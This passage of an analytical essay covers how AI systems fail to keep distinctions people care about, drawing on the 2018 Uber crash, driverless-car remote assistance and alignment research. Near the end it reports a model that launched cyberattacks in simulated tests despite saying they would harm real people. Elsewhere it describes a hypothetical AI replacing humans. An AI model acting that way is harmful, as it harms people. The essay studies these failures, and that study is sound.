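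Keeping the history alone might not have been enough. At 3.9 seconds, the "vehicle" label had lasted for 0.3 seconds, so the software had some recent positions to work with, but it still predicted that the object would follow the lane. The goals attached to the labels were also wrong for Herzberg. At 1.5 seconds, the software treated her as stationary and planned to steer around her on the right, but she was walking from left to right, into the car's planned path.

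The changing labels were a warning sign that Uber's software might lack a suitable category for Herzberg. Bobu and colleagues' robot treats a similar mismatch, between its features and a person's push, as evidence that it lacks a feature. Uber's software instead planned around each new label as if it were correct.

The car could instead have assigned a probability to each thing the object might be. Suppose slowing down unnecessarily does 1 unit of harm and hitting a person does 10,000. If slowing down would prevent the collision, the car should slow down whenever the probability that someone is crossing is above 1 in 10,000. Even a label that was right 99 percent of the time would be wrong 1 time in 100, which is far too often to ignore the other possibilities.

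But a car following this rule would slow down for almost everything, which could be dangerous in traffic. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, other vehicles rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times, although the NTSB does not attribute those collisions to needless braking. Uber's worry about false alarms shaped what its software did in an emergency.

### A warning 0.2 seconds before impact

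Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take harder or more sudden braking than the software was allowed to use. The software then followed these steps:

1. For one second, it held back from braking while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during this time. Uber called this "action suppression".
2. If braking within the limits could now prevent the collision, the software braked as hard as the limits allowed.
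3. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but gave no alert when the one-second pause began. The alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left, when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg. Even with full braking and no reaction time, the car would have needed about two seconds to stop. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

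Uber's plan therefore relied on the operator to notice the danger unprompted. She had been looking down for about five seconds, toward the place where she kept her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before impact. She had looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving during the trip, including one 26.5-second stretch on the same section of road.

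A person watching the road could have made the distinction that the software could not. A few nights later, under the same street lighting, a police officer driving slowly toward the site could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. It concluded that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

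The human in the off-switch game only has to answer a question, but the operator had to keep watching for hours in case something went wrong. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop checking a system that usually works. It cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail, so improving the software can make its supervision worse.

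Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. If each looked away 34 percent of the time, independently, both would look away at once only about 12 percent of the time. That estimate is rough, because colleagues affect each other's behavior and the second person also had to take notes on a laptop. But a colleague in the next seat might also have discouraged the operator from watching television.

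### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against their complacency, all of which it attributed to the company's poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

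The missing category appears outside the probable cause, in a separate finding that Uber failed to manage the foreseeable risks of its software's limitations, including its inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber used motorized dummies on a closed course to train operators for such pedestrians, a category its software lacked.

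Another safeguard might have saved Herzberg despite this gap. The car, a Volvo, came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. These systems were off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car also either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

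The NTSB criticized Uber's management as well as its software. The self-driving division had no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. It had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, which could have revealed phone use before anyone was hurt. According to *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019), Uber responded that it had safety policies and procedures, though not a formal plan.

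### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed nine months later with many changes.

| Kind of change | What Uber did |
|---|---|
| Added distinctions | Gave pedestrians away from crosswalks the possible goal of crossing; kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed |
| More caution under uncertainty | Removed the one-second pause; allowed hard braking just to reduce the severity of a crash; let braking force build up four times as fast; left Volvo's systems on; cut the top test speed from 45 to 25 mph |
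| Better human supervision | Put two people in each car again; installed a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds; limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift |

Uber then simulated the Tempe crash with newer software. This version labeled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and started braking early enough to avoid her. Uber ran the simulation itself, and because the software included several changes, the result does not show which mattered most.

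The two added distinctions differ in how much the designer has to foresee. The new goal helps only with pedestrians who cross the road, a case the designer had to think of first. Keeping an object's earlier positions could also help with a loose dog or a rolling tire, even if nobody had created a label for either.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the one-second pause, but its cars were then driving at speeds of up to 25 mph. At 25 mph, a car needs less than a third of the stopping distance it needs at 45 mph. On faster roads, a car has to react to objects that are further away and harder to identify, so false alarms might be more common.

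### When driverless cars ask for help in 2026

Many of today's driverless vehicles defer to remote staff rather than to someone in the driver's seat. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator critical of the industry, asked seven companies how this works. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, vehicles call on remote staff when they can't proceed or are unsure how to. The staff usually give advice and leave the driving to the software, although Tesla allows its staff to drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

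Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, gave one of the more detailed answers. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) explains that a truck asks for help when it would benefit from human judgment, for example at an unusual road closure. It follows the advice only if it can do so safely. If nobody answers, it makes a safe maneuver, such as leaving the freeway. At May Mobility, which runs driverless passenger vehicles, remote staff can suggest or approve choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behavior. According to the company's letter to Markey, the software must validate each suggestion before acting on it.

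Interiano does not describe how Aurora's trucks treat an object that fits none of their labels. Whatever the method, the truck has to handle the object safely by itself until someone replies. This is a large improvement on the Tempe design, in which the car kept going at about 40 mph while it waited for the operator. But a car that stops in a fast lane is also a hazard.

Remote staff would be too slow for a sudden emergency. Markey's office found that average delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds each way, with 250 for Waymo's staff in the Philippines. At 250 milliseconds, sending a question and getting an answer would take half a second, not counting time to think. A car going 45 mph travels 33 feet in that time.

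Attention is limited as well. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which provide more than 400,000 rides a week. Those agents could spend an average of at most one minute and 46 seconds on each ride. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this time the cars use, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles need help. Some of the 70 also have other duties. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that a US-based team handles crashes and safety incidents, and that only its members can move a stopped vehicle.

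The person who answers can also be wrong. The NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but this safeguard works only if the software can detect the mistake.

These arrangements also depend on the car detecting that it needs help. In November 2026, Waymo recalled more than 4,400 cars after nearly a dozen incidents of its vehicles entering closed freeway lanes. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the official description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. This could mean that the software registered the closures and drove in anyway, or that it merged closed lanes with open ones, in which case the closures would not have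 prompted a call for help.

A related recall concerned intersections where a person directs traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, also describes a Waymo that tried to overtake a police car weaving across a freeway to hold traffic back. Drivers who have never seen this maneuver usually slow down and stay behind, as Hogan did, because they can guess what the police want without a rule for it. Waymo had updated its software on November 6 to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes, but within days three of them drove into lanes marked off with cones.

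## Whether language models keep the distinctions people care about

Programmers chose the four labels in Uber's software, but nobody writes such a list for a large language model. The model learns by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text, and that text is full of distinctions people care about. A system that predicts human speech and behavior well must therefore represent many of those distinctions. On this view, merging is mostly a problem for narrow or crude systems, and capable AI should lose few of the distinctions that matter to people.

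Suppose a story reaches the sentence "He had not moved since midnight." If the man is asleep, the nurse may pull up his blanket, and if he is dead, she may phone his daughter. Suppose also that an earlier page settled which it is. A model that merges the two states has to make the same prediction either way. If nine in ten such men are asleep and the next lines always reveal the answer, merging costs the model an average of

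−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.47 bits

each time, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Training reduces this cost, so it pushes the model to separate the two states.

Training a model to predict text favors keeping a distinction to the extent that it comes up often and changes the text that follows, regardless of how much people care about it. If only one motionless man in a thousand is dead, treating the dead and the living as the same adds just 0.011 bits to the average prediction loss, although a dead man's daughter cares no less because such deaths are rare. The argument from prediction is therefore much stronger for differences that people often write about than for rare or unspoken ones.

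### When any good model must share a concept

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which one agent's concept must be recoverable from another agent's model. Two agents observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between them with a latent variable Λ, which it infers rather than observes. A latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

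- **Mediation.** Once you know Λ, learning X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** You can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Suppose a factory makes equal numbers of two kinds of dice, one with only even numbers and one with only odd numbers. Someone picks a die out of sight, rolls it twice and reads out the results. The kind of die is a natural latent because either roll reveals it and, once you know it, the first roll doesn't help you predict the second.

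An AI that merged the two kinds could not fully explain the rolls. Its latent would give the second roll a 50% chance of being even, but after a first roll of 4, the second is certain to be even. Given that latent, the first roll would still carry information about the second, which violates mediation. The AI could use a finer latent, such as the die's serial number, but any latent that accounts for the connection between the rolls has to separate the two kinds.

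The main theorem generalizes this. Suppose a person and an AI assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Then the person's latent is guaranteed to be a function of the AI's, whatever latent the AI uses, if and only if the person's latent is natural. Being a function of the AI's latent means that the AI's latent never gives the same value to two situations that the person's latent separates.

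The "only if" half has a short proof. The AI might use the first roll as its latent, since learning the same roll again doesn't help predict the second. The person's latent must then be a function of the first roll. By the same argument, it must also be a function of the second roll. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

Suppose each die is also red or blue, regardless of its kind, and the person wants to keep the red ones. The rolls don't reveal the color, so a latent that includes color isn't natural, and an AI can predict the rolls just as well without it. The color matters to the person but predicts nothing else that the AI observes. The patient whose pain never shows is a more serious example of the same problem.

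Most real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, but Wentworth and Lorell prove that a weaker guarantee still holds. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and finds the more common result in each batch. The batches usually agree unless the coin is nearly fair, so knowing one batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's result. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result.

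An average of 0.12 bits is compatible with a complete merge. A yes-or-no distinction whose rarer state occurs 1.6 percent of the time contains only 0.12 bits of uncertainty, so the guarantee would hold even if the other model put both states in one cell. As with the theorem of Richens and colleagues on competent agents, an approximate guarantee provides little information about rare events.

The theorem has other limits. Some pairs of observations have no natural latent. An AI that predicts better than people will also assign different probabilities than people do to some observations, and the theorem doesn't apply to those. Where it does apply, it proves that a translation exists but doesn't provide one. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

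They nevertheless expect many kinds of mind to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains the connection between the observations, which suits a system with limited capacity. It is also the largest summary that each observation reveals by itself, which suits a system that can't rely on any single input. They offer this as an intuition and support it by noting that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples. But the pressure to keep summaries small favors dropping a die's color as well as keeping the kind of die.

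*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) argues that work on natural latents has too few concrete examples and connects the mathematics to them too loosely. This criticism of the theory also affects how far the theorem supports the argument from prediction. Wentworth and Lorell's examples include coins, dice and the temperature of a gas, which can be measured from any small part of the gas. It is less obvious which two observations would each reveal whether someone has consented to something or has kept their dignity.

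### Broad categories match better than fine ones

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' categories with human ones. The human data came from three psychology studies from the 1970s and covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, fruit and birds. People had rated how typical each item was of its category. An orange, for instance, is a more typical fruit than a squash.

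The researchers took the embedding, or numerical code, for each item from more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters. These included the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and older systems such as BERT. Most of the newer models generate text one word at a time, while models like BERT were built to represent text.

| Question | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the model's groups match human categories? | Adjusted mutual information, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match | About 0.45 on average for the input layer and 0.55 for each model's best layer |
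| Are typical items closer to the category's name? | Rank correlation with people's ratings | Below 0.15 for most text-generating models, 0.38 for BERT |
| How economical are the groups? | Complexity plus spread, where lower is more economical | Models' groups scored lower than human categories |

In the first test, a standard clustering program sorted each model's embeddings into as many groups as there were human categories. Every model's groups matched the human categories better than chance, and model size made surprisingly little difference. One version of BERT, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times larger.

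The second test measured whether, for example, "robin" was closer to "bird" than the names of less typical birds were. The correlations with human typicality ratings were weak, and the layers that best separated the categories generally did worse on this test than the input layer. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss much of the structure inside them.

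The third test used the formula

score = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from each item to the center of its group),

with β set to 1. I(X; C) is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. Eight items in two groups of four, for example, give 1 bit. Shani and colleagues interpret the models' lower scores as a sign that the models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" concepts that support flexible reasoning.

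The comparison favors the models, however. It measures distance between embeddings, and the clustering program chooses groups that make those distances small. People formed their categories for other reasons, so human categories would probably score worse than the program's groups even if the models had kept every distinction people make.

The typicality result also doesn't show that models lose distinctions. "Robin" and "bat" keep separate embeddings, and the clustering program puts items together. A low correlation means that one simple measure of similarity doesn't follow people's ratings, but another way of reading the embeddings might. CLIP failed to use left-right differences that its encoder had recorded, which is a reason not to infer too much from similarity alone. Typicality is also different from utility, since someone who wants to eat a squash doesn't care how typical a fruit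 it is.

A more direct test would check whether a model's internal states and choices distinguish between paired situations that people value differently. Shani and colleagues could not examine closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because their method needs access to embeddings. Most public evidence on the leading models of 2026 is therefore behavioral, and much of it supports the argument from prediction. For example, the best models answered nearly all the easy prompts correctly on the exam by Kelly and colleagues.

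Correct answers are weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues point out in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that a short exam works for people because people misunderstand concepts in familiar ways. The same exam is a valid test of a model only if the model's misunderstandings resemble human ones. A nursing student who can explain how to tell sleep from death is unlikely to confuse the two just because a chart lists the patient's details in a different order. A model might, and an exam designed to catch students' mistakes would not test for this.

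### What Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree about

More capable systems might think less like people. Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that some summaries of the world are natural enough for many kinds of mind to converge on them. Several posts argue against it, including *Abstractions are not Natural*. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) suggests that this hypothesis explains most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI safety. Yudkowsky had written that an AI would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

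Wentworth argues that if the hypothesis fails badly, no one can rely on an AI to follow instructions, because the AI's internal concepts can't accurately express what the instructions mean. An AI that cared about "humans" would care about its own version of the concept, and might replace people with something that fitted that version better and took fewer resources. Wentworth considers a 99 percent chance of disaster reasonable in that case. If the hypothesis holds, most human concepts have a fairly short translation into the AI's, and many approaches to alignment could work. Wentworth put the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point at about 10 to 20 percent.

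Wentworth imagines an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields, to show how a capable AI could manage without human concepts. It can predict what people will say and do because its model contains them in full physical detail, but its reasoning never uses concepts like "company" or "consent". This AI merges nothing, so by the condition in the first section, it has all the cells it needs to compute a person's utility. But it lacks the map h from physical states to human concepts, and that map could be very long when written in terms of quantum fields. The dispute is therefore partly about merging and partly about how hard h is to specify.

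Yudkowsky's reply in the discussion of Wentworth's post is more qualified than the original claim. He would not be surprised if an advanced AI had distinct thoughts about electrons, since the concept helps with prediction. He expects AI and human concepts to differ more when they relate to action, and most when they are *reflective*, meaning that their boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, an AI that experiences nothing like effort might have seven categories for how problems yield to different methods, but none that matches the human idea of "easy to understand". Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective. Wentworth agrees that many of them are, and mentions people's concern for their own emotions and their wish to control their own futures.

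Some commenters answered that reflective concepts still help to predict people, because a model of human behavior needs some account of what people are trying to achieve. Human values should therefore appear in it fairly explicitly. One objection was that people often act against the values they profess. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a good predictor would represent professed values too, because people use them to describe themselves. Bushnaq compared this to predicting students' mistakes on a math problem, which is easier for someone who knows the right answer.

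David Jilk argues that a completely alien AI would be less dangerous than it sounds. If it couldn't understand human concepts, it couldn't learn from human books and would have to rediscover science through slow experiments. An AI that understood enough to use human science would probably also understand much about human values. This is a strong argument against a total failure to understand human concepts, but a partial failure could still matter. For example, an AI could learn all of chemistry from textbooks and still misjudge what counts as consent.

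In another exchange, the commenter ozziegooen suggested that an AI with strange concepts could predict whether a person would say that something counts as "the company", and use that answer. Another commenter, dxu, replied that training can check such predictions only while a real person supplies the answers. When no one is overseeing it, the AI has to rely on its own idea of what a person would have approved, and that idea may have matched people's judgments in training for the wrong reasons. Ebenezer Dukakis thought that training on so much English would produce a solid translation between the model's concepts and human language, and that failures after training would usually be obvious enough for companies to fix. The claim about obvious failures is more plausible for a chatbot that misuses a common word than for damage that its users never see.

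The commenters also disagreed about evidence from inside language models. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into a large number of simpler features. Many of these looked like familiar concepts. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was related to features for San Francisco and Alcatraz. One commenter considered this nearly conclusive evidence for Wentworth's side.

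The first author on OpenAI's study disagreed. One feature in GPT-2 seemed to respond to the word "stop", but it ignored most uses of the word and responded to phrases such as "don't stop". The examples that activate a feature most strongly can make it look much simpler than it is. OpenAI's largest autoencoder for GPT-4 had 16 million features, but when GPT-4 was restricted to them, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features show that GPT-4 represents some recognizable concepts, but they leave most of what it computes unexplained.

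Yudkowsky guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether training can reliably point an AI at a goal, even if its model contains the right concept. Wentworth doubted that this was the source, because he doesn't expect present training methods to do so either. Another commenter explained that an AI can predict how highly people would rate an outcome without aiming to choose outcomes that people rate highly.

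### Absent, unused and underweighted distinctions

An AI may act as if two states were the same for at least three reasons. Its model may not contain the distinction. The model may contain it, but the AI may not use it when choosing actions. Or the AI may use it but give it too little weight to change its choice.

Suppose again that one pile of old papers in ten contains a document the owner needs. Throwing away a pile adds 10 for tidiness, and losing a needed document subtracts 60, so throwing away a pile with such a document has a value of −50. Three kinds of AI would still throw away every pile. One can't tell which piles contain a needed document, so it uses the average value for every pile, 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 4. Another can recognize the documents but chooses only by tidiness, so it values throwing away any pile at 10. A third counts the owner's loss at a tenth of its true size, so it values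 throwing away a pile with a needed document at 10 − 6 = 4.

They respond differently if the owner explains that losing a document would actually cost 200.

| Distinction | Value of throwing away rubbish | Value of throwing away a needed document | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | −10 | −10 | Keeps every pile |
| Present but unused | 10 | 10 | Throws every pile away |
| Used at a tenth of its weight | 10 | −10 | Keeps only the needed documents |
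| Used at full weight | 10 | −190 | Keeps only the needed documents |

The owner could ask the AI to sort the piles without throwing anything away. Only the first AI would fail. The test shows whether an AI has the distinction, but not how much it affects the AI's decisions, so a designer who tested only knowledge would consider the other three safe. To tell whether an AI ignores the distinction or gives it too little weight, the designer has to change the stakes and watch what the AI does. Even then, the designer couldn't tell a very small weight from none unless the stakes were very large.

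Adding a distinction to the world model helps only the first AI. The other two already have that distinction in theirs, so they need a change in how they choose.

Language models can know a distinction and still not act on it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found this in Anthropic's Mythos 5 model (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). In simulated replays of a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, the model often launched attacks even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This is not merging, because the model could draw the relevant distinction when asked.

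A language model can also understand a distinction in general but be unable to apply it to a particular case. It may have read thousands of stories about lost wills, but if a will looks like any other sheet of paper in the camera image, it can't tell a pile of papers that contains a will from one that doesn't. Its world model merges those two states as completely as if it had never come across a will. But its general knowledge still gives it a rough idea of the odds and reason to think that a mistake would be serious, and it knows enough to ask the owner, "Could there be a will in here?"
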